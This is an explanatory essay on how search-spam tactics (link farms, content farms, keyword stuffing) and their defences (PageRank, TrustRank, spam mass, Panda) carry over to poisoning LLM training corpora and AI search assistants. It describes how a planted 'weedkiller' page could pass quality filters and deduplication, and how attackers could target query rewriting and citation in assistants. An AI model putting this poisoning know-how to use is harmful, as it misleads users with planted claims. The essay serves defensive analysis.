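# Lessons from search engine spam for defending AI training and retrieval data

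## How search engines, training corpora and AI search assistants take in the web

Search spam, or black-hat search engine optimization (SEO), means changing pages, links or sites to deceive a search engine into ranking them higher than they deserve. The practice is about as old as commercial web search, and newspapers were writing about it by 1996. Companies that build language models now train them on billions of crawled web pages and run assistants that look up pages while answering questions. This gives people who had a reason to manipulate search rankings a reason to manipulate language models as well.

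Generative engine optimization (GEO) is marketers' term for writing or placing web content so that AI search assistants cite it or recommend its subject. GEO can be honest, as when a shop corrects its opening hours so that chatbots get them right, but it can also be deceptive. *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (Phan Nay, 2026) describes a consultant who paid about US$80 for a press release calling their own book "bestselling" and got Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google's search results, to present it as a bestseller.

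### How a search engine ranks pages, and what rank is worth

Google's guide to its search engine divides the work into crawling, indexing and serving. A crawler is a program that downloads pages and follows their links to find more, because the web has no central register. The index is the database of what those pages contain. While building it, Google groups pages with similar content and picks one to represent the group. When someone types a query, the software finds matching pages in the index and orders them by ranking signals, which are measurable properties of a page or site. Google says hundreds of factors are relevant. It does not sell places in the ranking, so a site owner who wants a higher one has to make a better page or manipulate the signals.

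Higher-ranked search results get far more clicks. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), the press release on a €2.42 billion fine against Google, reports that the ten results on the first page together get about 95% of clicks on a desktop computer. The top result gets about 35%, and the first result on page two gets about 1%. When the same result moved from first place to third, it lost about half its clicks, so position itself, and not only the quality of the result, accounts for a good part of the traffic.

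The first signal that spammers ruined was the keywords meta tag, a hidden line in a page's code where the owner could list what the page was about. Two early engines, Infoseek and AltaVista, were reading the tag by early 1996, and four of the seven major crawler-based engines were reading it by mid-1997, according to ClickZ's *Death of a Meta Tag*. Site owners filled it with misleading words or repeated one word many times. In an example from Google (2009), Bob adds the name of Alice's company to the tag on his own site. Lycos dropped the tag in 1998. AltaVista supported it until July 2002, when its director of search cited "the high incidence of keyword repetition and spam". According to ClickZ, Google never supported it.

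Filling in the tag took little effort, and visitors never saw it, so a false keyword could bring in traffic without embarrassing anyone. Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to the META Tag?* quotes an essay in which Cory Doctorow gives the underlying reason, that people lie. More generally, any signal that a page's author can freely set loses its value once a search engine rewards it. Google's founders, Brin and Page, had reached much the same conclusion by 1998. Their paper *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* observed that any text which users do not see "is abused to manipulate search engines", and it put more weight on evidence from outside the page, above all the links from other pages, which it used to calculate a PageRank score. Such evidence is harder to fake because it normally takes other people's cooperation, but it can be faked, and much of the later history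 of search spam is about making that easier.

### The training path

Security researchers use the term "poisoned document" for a page or passage planted so that a model that trains on it or reads it behaves as the planter wants. An example would be a page of seemingly independent gardening advice that a weedkiller manufacturer publishes to influence models that learn from it, and which falsely says that the company's product is the safest one for lawns.

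Most open pretraining corpora, the large bodies of text from which language models first learn, start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of crawled web pages. Paris (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, lists C4, The Pile, RefinedWeb, FineWeb and several others, and says the web portions of GPT and Llama are built on it too. Paris also points out that no filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched, so the choice of what to crawl is already a loose defence. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) counts 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains. About a third of the addresses were new to the archive, so a page does not have to be old or well established to get in.

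*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how much of a web crawl ends up in a training corpus. The Olmo team started with 104 Common Crawl releases, containing 252.6 billion documents, and extracted the plain text from each page. It then applied quality filters, the rules and classifiers that decide which crawled pages stay in a corpus. These removed pages whose addresses were on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, along with pages that were too short, too long, full of symbols or highly repetitive, pages with common spam phrases, and pages not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents. Deduplication, the removal of copies and near-copies, cut these to 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored the remaining documents for quality, and the team used those scores to sample the training mix, repeating some of the higher-scoring text.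 The final mix holds 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one for every eighty in the original crawl, and they supply 76% of the training text.

Discarding 79 of every 80 pages is less of an obstacle to spammers than it sounds, because most of the discarded pages are duplicated, malformed or in the wrong language. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes another corpus drawn from Common Crawl, reports the spam step separately. Removing exact copies reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. A blacklist of spam and adult sites then removed only 5.5% of the remainder.

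The weedkiller page would probably survive all of these steps, because it sits on a clean domain, is written in ordinary English prose, and doesn't duplicate text published elsewhere. It might even score well on the Olmo team's quality classifier, which was trained to favour text that resembles plain explanations from a question-and-answer forum and conversations with chatbots over text that resembles a general sample of the web. Anyone with a chatbot can easily produce the favoured style. The team also published the classifier, as open projects do, so the manufacturer could score drafts before putting one online. During deduplication, the team kept the page with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near-identical pages, so in principle someone could republish a popular page with one sentence changed and have the altered copy replace the original.

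A web page that passes one developer's filters tends to pass others' too. *FLUX* (2026) calls the core design of existing Common Crawl pipelines "largely homogeneous", and some developers reuse corpora that others have already filtered. *OPEN-1B* (2026), for example, describes a small model whose developers relied on the filtering in two existing web corpora, added a score cutoff for one of them, and did no further deduplication. An attacker who gets a page past one widely used filter may therefore reach models whose developers never examined the page.

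Defenders can intervene at the crawl, the blocklist, the rules, the deduplication, the classifier and the final mix. Apart from the blocklist, the filters rely almost entirely on a page's own text, which its author controls, and they don't check whether that text is true. The Olmo team chose its mix of topics by how well small trial models did on benchmark tasks, and a lie about one brand of weedkiller would not change those scores. In *Google Bard is a glorious reinvention of black-hat SEO spam and keyword-stuffing*, Bjarnason argued in May 2023 that language models are to modern search what the meta tag was to AltaVista. The essay is a polemic against a chatbot that has since been superseded, but the comparison describes fairly well how corpus builders select pages.

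### The retrieval path

The same page can also reach the public without being used for training, through an AI search assistant. In this kind of system, a language model searches the web and writes an answer from the pages it retrieves. In *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) examined five commercial assistants, such as ChatGPT Search and Perplexity, and five open-source ones. They found that the ten systems share a sequence of three phases.

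In the first phase, the system determines what the user wants and whether it needs to search. At least eight of the ten systems then rewrite the question into one or more new queries. In an example from Google's guide for site owners, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model runs related searches such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Rewriting helps defenders because it removes the odd phrasings and rare word combinations that spammers like to target. It also gives attackers new targets, since a weedkiller manufacturer who can guess the rewritten queries can write a page for each.

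Next the system fetches candidate pages, usually through an existing search engine, and re-ranks them for relevance. The old defences of web search also apply at this step. For example, Google's AI answers can include only pages that are in Google's ordinary index and eligible to appear in ordinary results. An operator can also restrict the search to a list of chosen domains, or draw on several sources so that no single one can poison the answer. Attackers can use the usual tricks of search spam, along with whatever kind of text the re-ranking step ranks highly.

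Finally, the model writes an answer and cites some of the pages. It may leave out a page that reads like junk, which gives defenders another chance to block an attack. It may also follow a page too closely, since Chen and colleagues note that adversarial text can capture a model's attention at this stage. An attacker can succeed to different degrees. The system may retrieve the planted text (exposure), cite the page (citation), or repeat the page's claim or name its product in the answer (mention). The weedkiller manufacturer cares most about the mention and doesn't need the citation.

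Google plays down the danger. Its guide tells site owners that seeking inauthentic mentions around the web "isn't as helpful as it might seem", because its AI features depend on the same ranking and spam-blocking systems as the rest of its search engine. Google has an interest in discouraging the practice, and the US$80 bestseller suggests that those systems do not catch everything. Google's written spam rules have explicitly covered AI answers too since May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026).

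### Why a defence may not carry over

Mistakes last much longer in a trained model than in a ranking. When Google's software or a human reviewer identifies spam, Google can demote the site or remove it from the results, and the damage can end within days. The web text in *Olmo 3* stops at the end of 2024, and the model came out about a year later. If the weedkiller page was in that text, the model would have learned from it even if the owner had deleted the page in January 2025. Pretraining took more than 90% of the project's computing, so retraining without the page would take nearly as much computing as the first attempt. Developers can train a finished model not to repeat a particular falsehood, but only after somebody notices it. An answer built from retrieved pages is easier to repair, because removing the page from the index keeps it out of later searches, though this doesn't undo anything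 the model already learned from the page in training.

People using a search engine can also judge sources more easily than people using an AI assistant. Someone looking at ten links can compare them, skip a site that looks shady, or notice after clicking that the gardening advice comes with a large advertisement for one brand. This protection is limited, since many people click whatever comes first. An assistant gives one answer in its own even tone, and users don't see what the source page looks like, often the best clue to its purpose, unless they open the citation.

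Search companies get feedback from users, while builders of training corpora get very little. A search company sees what people click and can use those data to improve its results, as the European Commission noted in the Google case. It also receives complaints about spam. An archived page comes with an address, a crawl date and its text, but no record of whether visitors found it useful or left at once. Even weak evidence of a page's popularity can be lost when a corpus is built. The Olmo team regarded the number of copies of a page as a weak sign of quality, but gave it up to deduplicate thoroughly.

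### Three questions for each case

Because of these differences, remedies from search can't simply be applied to AI, and each episode raises the question of whether the tactic still works against a corpus or an assistant. Keyword stuffing in an invisible tag mostly doesn't, because text extraction discards the tag, but flattering text in plain view does.

A defence that is far too expensive for training data may be affordable in retrieval, because an assistant checks far fewer pages. If a check costs a hundredth of a cent per page, running it on every raw document collected for *Olmo 3* would cost about $25 million, and running it only on the documents left after deduplication would cost about $1 million. An assistant that reads twenty pages for one answer could run the same check on all of them for a fifth of a cent.

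A defense is also weaker if attackers can easily adapt to it. Ignoring the meta tag took search engines very little effort, and spammers could do nothing to make the tag useful again, but they could still use visible text and links. A blocklist is even weaker, because the owner of a blocked site can move the same pages to a new domain.

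## Link farms against PageRank, and the TrustRank defence

A spammer has to own or influence pages to fake the links behind Brin and Page's PageRank score, but pages cost little to create. By 1999 spammers were building link farms, groups of sites that link to one another, or to one target, to raise link-based scores. The early farms exploited the search engine Inktomi, which dropped pages with few inbound links from its main index. PageRank weighs links instead of just counting them, which made farming more complicated but didn't end it.

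### How a farm manufactures PageRank

The PageRank of a page p is

PR(p) = (1 − c)/N + c × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

Here N is the number of pages on the web, the sum runs over every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on q. The damping factor c is between 0 and 1, usually 0.85. Each page divides most of its score equally among the pages it links to, so a link is worth most when it comes from a high-scoring page with few other links. Since the scores depend on one another, a search engine starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores barely change.

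The formula also describes someone surfing the web at random. With probability c, the surfer clicks one of the links on the current page. Otherwise, the surfer jumps to a page picked at random from the whole web. The more often the surfer visits a page, the higher its PageRank. Because of the random jumps, every page gets a minimum score of (1 − c)/N. A link farm works by collecting these minimum scores in one place.

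Suppose the weedkiller manufacturer has a product page that nobody links to. Scores here are multiplied by N, so the average page scores about 1. With c at 0.85, the product page scores 0.15. The manufacturer then puts up 100 farm pages, each with a single link to the product page. Each farm page scores 0.15 and passes on 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, so the product page rises to 0.15 + 100 × 0.1275 = 12.9. If the product page links back to the farm pages, most of the score it passes on returns to it, and its score rises to 46.5.

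Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, proved that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score. With k farm pages and no links from outside, the target's score, again multiplied by N, is (ck + 1)/(1 + c). The table shows this score for several farm sizes and damping factors.

| Farm pages | c = 0.5 | c = 0.85 | c = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
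| 10 | 4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 34 | 46.5 | 49.2 |
| 1,000 | 334 | 460 | 488 |

The target page's gain grows almost in proportion to the number of pages in the farm. A higher damping factor, c, raises the target's score only modestly, but it lowers the score of a page with no incoming links, so the target's advantage over such a page grows quickly. A farm of 100 pages multiplies the target's score by 68 when c is 0.5 and by 985 when c is 0.95. A search engine could weaken farms by lowering c, but it would discount legitimate links just as much.

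Spammers can also cooperate. Suppose two of them have farms of 100 pages each, and their target pages link to each other instead of back to the farms. At the usual damping factor, both targets' scores rise from 46.5 to 86, because neither target passes any score to farm pages, which nobody needs to find. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina wrote that spammers already widely used all the structures in their paper. The cost of domains and hosting, and the time required, limited a farm's size.

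Search engines also use the words of a link as a description of the page it leads to. "Google bombs" exploit this: many people link to one page using the same phrase, so that the page ranks for that phrase even if it doesn't contain it. The best-known example made George W. Bush's official biography the top result for "miserable failure" in 2003. Google changed its link analysis in 2007 to reduce the effect of such campaigns.

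### TrustRank

Search companies employed people to find spam by hand, which was slow and expensive. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) proposed having experts identify a small number of good sites instead, then following links from those sites to find others. The method relies on "approximate isolation", the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Good pages do sometimes link to spam, because spammers post links on unmoderated message boards. Some also set up a "honey pot", a useful page, such as a copy of software documentation, that attracts honest links and passes their benefit to spam pages through hidden links.

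The method starts by looking for pages from which trust can spread widely. It reverses every link on the web and runs PageRank on the result, so that a page scores well if it links to many pages that in turn link to many others. An expert goes down the list ranked by this "inverse PageRank" and keeps the good pages as seeds. The search engine then runs PageRank again with the links in their original direction, but shares out the minimum score among the seeds alone. This means that whenever the random surfer gets bored, it jumps to a seed. Trust spreads from the seeds along their links and weakens at every step, because each page splits its trust among its links and the damping factor reduces it further.

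This defeats the weedkiller farm. Its 100 pages no longer get 0.15 each automatically. They each score 0, so they pass on 0.85 × 0 = 0, and a million such pages would also pass on 0.

The farm can gain only if a trusted page links to it. Say the web has a million pages and 200 seeds. On the same scale as before, each seed receives 0.15 × 1,000,000/200 = 750. If one seed has 50 links and one of them leads to the weedkiller page, that link adds 0.85 × 750/50 = 12.75 to the page's score. The weedkiller page can then recycle this trust by exchanging links with a single farm page, which raises its score to 45.9, nearly what it got from 100 farm pages under ordinary PageRank. A link from a page one step further out, again with 50 links, would add only 0.22 before recycling. TrustRank therefore makes the number of farm pages irrelevant and a link close to a seed very valuable, which gave spammers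 a reason to seek such links.

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on the whole index of the AltaVista search engine as of August 2003. To save computing, they merged several billion pages into about 31 million sites. They took the 25,000 sites with the highest inverse PageRank and found a lot of spam among them, because spammers had copied an entire web directory to get its outgoing links. They then dropped every site that no major directory listed, which left about 7,900. Gyöngyi checked the top 1,250 by hand and kept the 178 that were free of spam and had a clearly identifiable authority behind them, such as a government body, a university or a company.

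"Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" tested whether trust from 178 seed sites could separate good sites from spam among 31 million sites. The study divided the sites into 20 groups by PageRank, each with 5% of the total score, and sampled 50 sites from each group. Of the 1,000 sampled sites, 748 were usable, and 135 of those were spam. Spam made up almost 20% of the usable sites in the second-highest PageRank group and as much as 50% in lower groups. Regrouping the sites by TrustRank left virtually no spam in the top five groups. Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell seven groups on average, while good sites mostly stayed in the same group.

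TrustRank did much less well as a filter. A search engine that kept only the sites in the top ten TrustRank groups would have kept 55% of the good sites in the test sample, and 14% of the sites it kept would still have been spam, compared with 18% without a filter. The sample deliberately favoured prominent sites, and one of the inventors did all the judging, so these percentages don't describe the web as a whole. They suggest that TrustRank is good at picking reliable sites for the top of a list but poor at deciding which sites to discard.

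### Spam mass

A low trust score is ambiguous because an obscure honest site and a spam site can both have one. In 2006, the three inventors of TrustRank and Pavel Berkhin proposed a measure called spam mass that partly solves this problem. A page's estimated spam mass is its ordinary PageRank minus the part that comes from a large set of known good pages. Dividing the estimated spam mass by the page's PageRank gives its relative spam mass.

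The weedkiller page with its 100-page farm has a PageRank of 46.5, none of which comes from good pages, so its relative spam mass is 100%. A popular gardening site might have the same PageRank but get 40 of its 46.5 points from good pages, so its relative mass is 14%. A new site with no inbound links also gets nothing from good pages, but its PageRank is only 0.15, and the method ignores pages with a low PageRank. It looks for pages that have a high PageRank but get none of it from good pages. Honest sites can fit that description too, if they belong to a community that the set of good pages barely covers.

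### Bought links, hacked sites and Penguin

Once search engines discounted link farms, spammers gained more from links on real sites. They bought links from site owners, posted them in blog comments, took over expired domains that still had good links, and broke into respectable sites to insert links there. A bought link on a real newspaper's site looks much like one an editor chose. TrustRank cannot distinguish them either, because it treats every link on a good site as the owner's endorsement.

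Google's best-known answer was the Penguin update of April 2012. Google announced in *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012) that the update would lower the rankings of sites that broke its guidelines, but it didn't reveal which signals it used. One of its examples was a page of "spun", or automatically reworded, text that made no sense and contained links unrelated to the words around them. Google expected an ordinary user to notice the effect on about 3.1% of English queries and 5% of queries in Polish, where there was more spam. In practice, the update seemed mainly to hit sites with too many low-quality inbound links, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Penguin Update 3 Released, Impacts 0.3% Of English-Language Queries* (2012). Cutts reported in *Penguin 2.0 rolled out today* (2013) that a new version a year later noticeably changed another 2.3% of English-language queries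 in the US.

Punishing a site for its inbound links deters people from buying them, but it also lets competitors sabotage the site, because owners can't control who links to them. The weedkiller manufacturer could point a farm at a rival's product page and hope that Google would demote it. Penguin's penalties also lasted a long time, because Google refreshed the list of affected sites only occasionally, and an owner who had cleaned up had to wait for the next refresh to recover.

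Since September 2016, according to Google's *Penguin is now part of our core algorithm* (2016), Penguin has updated soon after Google recrawls a page, and it "devalues spam" instead of lowering the ranking of the whole site. A bad link now mostly does nothing, so attacking a rival with links is largely pointless. Google also needs less certainty before it acts, because a mistake makes an honest site lose the benefit of one link, not its business. The disadvantage is that a spammer whose bought links don't work loses only the money spent on them and can try again with others.

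### How links decide what Common Crawl collects

Text extraction removes links, so a language model's training text doesn't show how many sites link to a page. Links still influence which pages reach the corpus, because Common Crawl uses them to decide how much to take from each site.

Common Crawl's engineer Sebastian Nagel has described the process in some detail. In the slides of Nagel (2023), in *Common Crawl*, the crawler used PageRank until 2012. For some years after that it relied on lists donated by the search engine blekko, partly to avoid web spam. Since 2017 it has used a measure called harmonic centrality, calculated on a map of links between domains:

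H(v) = Σ 1/d(v,u)

For every other domain u, d is the number of links on the shortest path from u to v. A domain that links directly to v adds 1 to v's score, a domain two links away adds 1/2, and so on.

Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* calls harmonic centrality harder to game than PageRank, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose the weedkiller manufacturer registers 100 domains that nobody else links to, and links them all to the product site. They add exactly 100 points, and putting more pages on each domain adds nothing, since the map counts a domain once. Now suppose the site gets a single link from a hub that a million domains link to directly and another 50 million reach in two steps. That link adds 1 + 500,000 + 16.7 million, or about 17 million points, far more than a farm could add. But a good link's advantage over a farm is even larger here than under TrustRank, and because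 the map works by domain, a link on a forgotten user page could count for as much as one on the home page, provided the crawler can read it and the site hasn't marked it "nofollow".

A domain's rank determines its budget, the number of addresses that Common Crawl will sample or fetch from it. In 2022 the budget ranged from up to 35 million addresses for each of the top domains down to 1,000 for a domain that ranked below 64 million or that the crawler had never seen. The method was still in use in October 2024, when Nagel replied in Allison's *URL seeds?* (2024) that a domain's harmonic centrality rank sets its sample size. Nagel (2022) explained in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project* that chance also affects which addresses the crawler adds.

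Links influence how much of a site Common Crawl collects, but a site needs very few of them to be included. The August 2026 crawl averaged about 65 pages per domain, far below the 2022 limit of 1,000 addresses for an unknown domain. A manufacturer with ten pages about weedkiller would gain little from a higher limit. A spammer with 100,000 pages would benefit from one, but could achieve the same result without a better rank by spreading the pages over a hundred new domains, which together have a limit of 100,000 addresses. A link farm's domains are therefore useful for hosting pages, even if their links are worthless.

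Common Crawl ran into a similar problem soon after the switch. *Common Crawl's First In-House Web Graph* (Nagel, 2017) introduced the new ranking in May of that year and listed "less influence from spam" among its features. In October the crawler reached a cluster of linked spam sites and collected 56 million pages, 1.5% of that month's crawl, from 70,000 of their domains. The links it found there led to 320,000 domains with 2.5 billion subdomains. Nagel wrote in his slides that "it's ok if some" spam is contained in the data, but visiting each subdomain takes the crawler time, so Common Crawl capped the number it visits per domain and began to block the worst clusters.

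Its method of finding them resembles spam mass. A domain with a poor rank and a huge number of subdomains or outgoing links is suspicious, because its size is out of proportion to its support from the rest of the web. In 2021 the domain at the top of the list ranked around 34 millionth and had almost a million subdomains. Blogspot.com had over five million, but it ranked 24th, so the rule did not flag it. Once the rule finds a few members of a cluster, following their links leads to the others. The rule needs almost no training data, which matters because such clusters change quickly, but it would miss the weedkiller manufacturer's ten pages.

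Common Crawl (2026) says that SEO practitioners use harmonic centrality ranks to choose where to seek links, and describes a free tool, built by the consultant Metehan Yesilyurt, that shows the ranks of about 18 million domains. Practitioners hope that a better rank will bring more frequent crawling, more copies in the archive and a larger share of training data. The larger share is doubtful. The Olmo team's deduplication, for example, would have left only one copy of a page that Common Crawl had captured fifty times. A larger crawl budget helps a site that has many different pages, but those pages still have to pass the quality filters.

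Links probably matter more to assistants, which usually get their candidate pages from a search engine. Google still named PageRank as one of its signals in the 2016 post. Common Crawl quotes preliminary figures from the marketer Brie Moreau suggesting that a site ranked first on Google has a 46–48% chance of being cited by an AI system, compared with about 20% for a site ranked tenth. High-ranking pages may simply be better, so this doesn't prove that rank causes citations. But an assistant will at least consider a farmed page that the search engine ranks near the top, which is one reason Chen and colleagues tested link-farm pages directly on AI search systems.

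### Could a vetted seed set protect a corpus or an assistant?

Running TrustRank on today's web would cost very little compared with training a large model. Common Crawl publishes the link graph for free, and a laptop with 32 GiB of memory can process a graph of about 100 million domains, according to a reply in the mailing-list thread *Page Rank in 2025*. The main expense would be vetting the seeds. Gyöngyi's manual checks took weeks, and a modern project would need many more seeds, as well as people to recheck them periodically.

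Accuracy is a bigger problem. If TrustRank performed as it did in 2003, a corpus builder who used it as a filter would throw away 45% of the good sites to cut the share of spam from 18% to 14%. A trusted site can also be wrong. The weedkiller manufacturer is a real company with an identifiable authority behind its website, so the site might even qualify as a seed, and its false claim about safety would then have a very high trust score.

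The damage to small and new sites would also be worse than in search. In the AltaVista index, more than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no inbound links, and TrustRank gave them all a score of zero. Gyöngyi and colleagues saw little harm in this, because such sites ranked near the bottom anyway. People could still find them with a specific enough query. But if a corpus builder deletes every site with zero trust, the training data loses any information those sites contain about, for example, an obscure plant or a local dialect.

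Non-English sites would probably suffer most. In the 2003 test, Gyöngyi couldn't judge 43 of the 1,000 sample sites, mostly East Asian ones, because they had no English translation. An expert can't approve a site as a seed without being able to read it, and trust that starts on English sites will mostly flow to other English sites. Common Crawl already favours English, which made up 46.6% of its pages in 2022, up from 44.0% in 2018. Nagel's explanations include that the crawler requests English versions of pages and runs in Virginia. Adding a link-based trust score would favour English pages a second time.

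Choosing seeds separately for each community can reduce this bias. *Topical TrustRank* divided the seeds by subject and calculated trust separately for each one. The same could work for languages, but it would require reviewers who know each language. Common Crawl has been looking for such reviewers for a related purpose. Since October 2024, volunteers have been sending it addresses of pages in other languages to add to its starting list, and Vaughan (2025), in *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers*, asked native speakers to check that the links were good. Common Crawl uses this vetted list to bring sites in, and a bad entry does limited harm because the site still has to pass everybody's filters. The review is still useful because spammers can volunteer too.

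For a corpus, trust scores seem best suited to deciding how often to sample a site, with no site excluded for a score of zero. A builder could add a check like spam mass to catch large networks with no outside support. An assistant can rely on trust more heavily because it can decide question by question. If someone asks which weedkiller is safest and twenty sites offer an answer, the assistant loses little by preferring the sites close to a vetted seed. If the only page on a rare garden pest belongs to an amateur with no inbound links, the assistant can still use it and tell the reader that no other source supports it.

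## Content farms in Google's index and in a Slovak training corpus

Link analysis ignores a page's text. In the mid-2000s, that text often revealed spam because spammers generated it with crude programs that repeated keywords or strung random words together. In *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006) measured how much spam a search engine could catch from the text alone. Corpus builders still use several of the same measurements to choose training text for language models.

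### Catching spam by its text

The researchers started with 105 million pages collected by Microsoft's MSN Search crawler in August 2004. They inspected a random sample of 17,168 English pages and labelled 2,364 (13.8%) as spam. The true share on the web was probably higher, because the crawler already avoided some spam. They then looked for properties that differed between spam and legitimate pages and that a computer could measure with little computation.

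Compressing a page reveals how repetitive it is, because the program stores a repeated passage once and points back to it. A page that lists "cheap weedkiller" fifty times therefore shrinks much more than ordinary prose. The typical page shrank to about half its size. Of the sampled pages that shrank to a quarter of their size or less, 70% were spam.

Pages of random words don't compress unusually well, but their vocabulary is odd. On a typical English page, the 200 most common words, such as "the" and "of", make up about 38% of the text. Spam was more frequent among pages where they made up much less, apparently because some spammers drew words evenly from a dictionary. A spammer can get this mix right and still put the words in an order nobody would write, so the researchers also scored word sequences:

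score = −(1/k) × Σ log P(s)

The sum runs over every sequence s of consecutive words on the page, for example every three-word sequence, and k is the number of such sequences. P(s) is the sequence's share of all sequences in the collection. "Mow the lawn" is fairly common and keeps the score low, while "lawn the invoice" almost never occurs and raises it. Spam was more common at both extremes, probably because random text scores very high and repetitive pages score very low.

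None of these measurements worked well alone. The best, compression, caught only 27.9% of the spam and misjudged 12% of all pages. The researchers therefore combined dozens of measurements in decision trees, flowcharts of threshold tests that software derives from labelled examples. They trained ten trees in turn, each with extra weight on the pages that earlier trees got wrong, and combined their votes. On pages held back from training, the trees caught 86.2% of the spam and wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 non-spam pages, about 1.3%.

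Ntoulas and colleagues expected spammers to adapt, for example by adding common words to meaningless text. They thought a search engine only had to catch enough spam to make effective spam "more expensive than genuine content". Content farms got around this defense by producing something close to genuine content very cheaply.

### Content farms and Panda

A content farm is a site or network that mass-produces cheap pages to match what people search for. Farms typically paid freelancers very little to write quickly about subjects trending on Google, according to WNYC Studios, and one of them, Demand Media, went public at a value of more than $1.5 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push down ‘low-quality’ sites* (2011) gave the how-to site eHow as an example. Google engineer Hyung-Jin Kim recalled that some farms paid students 50 cents an article and published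 thousands of articles on each topic, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), an exhibit from the antitrust case against Google.

People wrote these articles, so the grammar and vocabulary were normal and a test for gibberish could detect little. Links weren't enough to identify them either, and advertisers still got traffic to large sites of useless content. Pandu Nayak, another Google engineer, said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) that this forced the company to develop new signals.

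Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) announced the best-known result, an update that Google later called Panda. It noticeably changed the results for 11.8% of queries in the US. Google compared it with data from a browser extension, released a week earlier, that let people block sites from their own results. The update addressed 84% of the few dozen domains that users blocked most, although Google hadn't used the blocking data to build it. When Google extended Panda to all English-language users in April, it began to use those data in some clear cases (Google, 2011). Other languages followed in August, and Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011) reported an effect on 6–9% of queries in most of them.

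Google's *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011) lists 23 questions that the company's engineers asked themselves about quality. Some concern the text, such as whether an article contains factual errors or original reporting. Others concern the site and its owner, such as whether a reader would give it their credit card details, whether it is a recognized authority, and whether it spreads mass-produced articles over a large network. Answering the second kind accurately requires information that isn't on the page.

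Google kept Panda's formula secret to make it harder to game, but it probably built Panda the way Kim says it builds most of its signals. Engineers collect data on page content, users' clicks and human raters' labels for sample pages, then run a regression to find the formula that best fits the data. With a formula fitted to the raters' labels, Google can estimate what raters would think of billions of pages they will never see.

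Panda also let weak pages lower the ranking of a whole site. This makes sense against a content farm, because 100,000 hasty articles on unrelated subjects are much stronger evidence of a farm than one hasty article about moss in lawns. Kim said in 2025 that Google's quality score was still "hugely important" and depended largely on the site. PageRank is one input to that score, and Kim described PageRank as relating to distance from a known good source, which sounds a lot like TrustRank.

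Judging whole sites penalizes good pages that sit among bad ones. Google advised owners of affected sites to delete weak pages, improve them or move them to a different domain. Farm owners could follow the same advice, and splitting a farm across many domains leaves less evidence on each.

Google's current rules forbid "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or software write them. Google's examples include AI-generated articles that add nothing for readers, automatic translations, pages stitched together from other sites, and the use of several sites to hide the scale of an operation.

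### A year of product reviews

Google has updated its ranking many times since Panda, and there is a good record of how the updates affected searches for product reviews. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, tracked the results of 7,392 such searches, including "best headphones" and "best anvils", from August 2022 to September 2023. For most of that time, they collected the top 20 results about every two weeks from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They chose product reviews because many contain affiliate links, which earn the reviewer a commission. A reviewer who depends on commissions may earn more by working on search rankings than by testing products.

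Pages with affiliate links made up 29% of the results from Google and just over 40% from the other two search engines. They made up only 2.35% of a large general collection of web pages, but that comparison is a little unfair because the queries were for reviews. A simple keyword search engine, run over that collection with the same queries, returned 18%. So either the commercial engines favoured pages with affiliate links, or the owners of those pages were better at getting them ranked. Of the 45 sites that appeared most often in Google's results, the researchers classed four as outright spam and another seven as review farms. On DuckDuckGo, 19 of 62 were spam.

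Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking during the study. Spam sites often disappeared within two weeks of a change. The number of affiliate links in the results also fell, then gradually rose again before the next change. The data are more positive than the study's title suggests, since Google's results improved somewhat over the year and Bing greatly reduced the number of the most link-heavy pages in its results between February and August 2023. But the vocabulary of the ranked pages became more repetitive on all three engines, and the researchers thought overall quality might not have improved.

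Even the researchers sometimes disagreed about whether a site was a magazine, a review farm or spam. Their measurements of text and page structure correlated almost perfectly with rank when averaged over thousands of pages, but couldn't predict the rank of a single page, and a spam filter has to judge pages individually.

A Google spokesperson objected in Fortune (2024) that the study was narrowly focused on product reviews and revealed little about the billions of other searches people make. That is true, although spammers also have the most to gain from product reviews. The study's data end in September 2023, before most of the recent growth in machine-written text. Kim said in 2025 that people still complained about quality and that AI was making it worse.

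### 1.4 million pages of Slovak spam

Corpus builders also have to deal with content farms, and they get fewer complaints to learn from. FineWeb2, a public training corpus drawn from Common Crawl, contains text in more than a thousand languages. Its developers processed every language with one configurable recipe. They couldn't test each language individually, so they asked users to review the languages those users cared about. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) reviewed the Slovak text. Slovak has five million speakers and 26.5 million documents in the corpus.

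The researchers gave the search to an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The agent could count and group documents by site, date or language score without limit, but it could read only 300 of them. They told it to look for systematic defects but didn't name any kind of defect. They ran it three times, at $2.21 to $2.84 a run, and it found the same enormous content farm each time.

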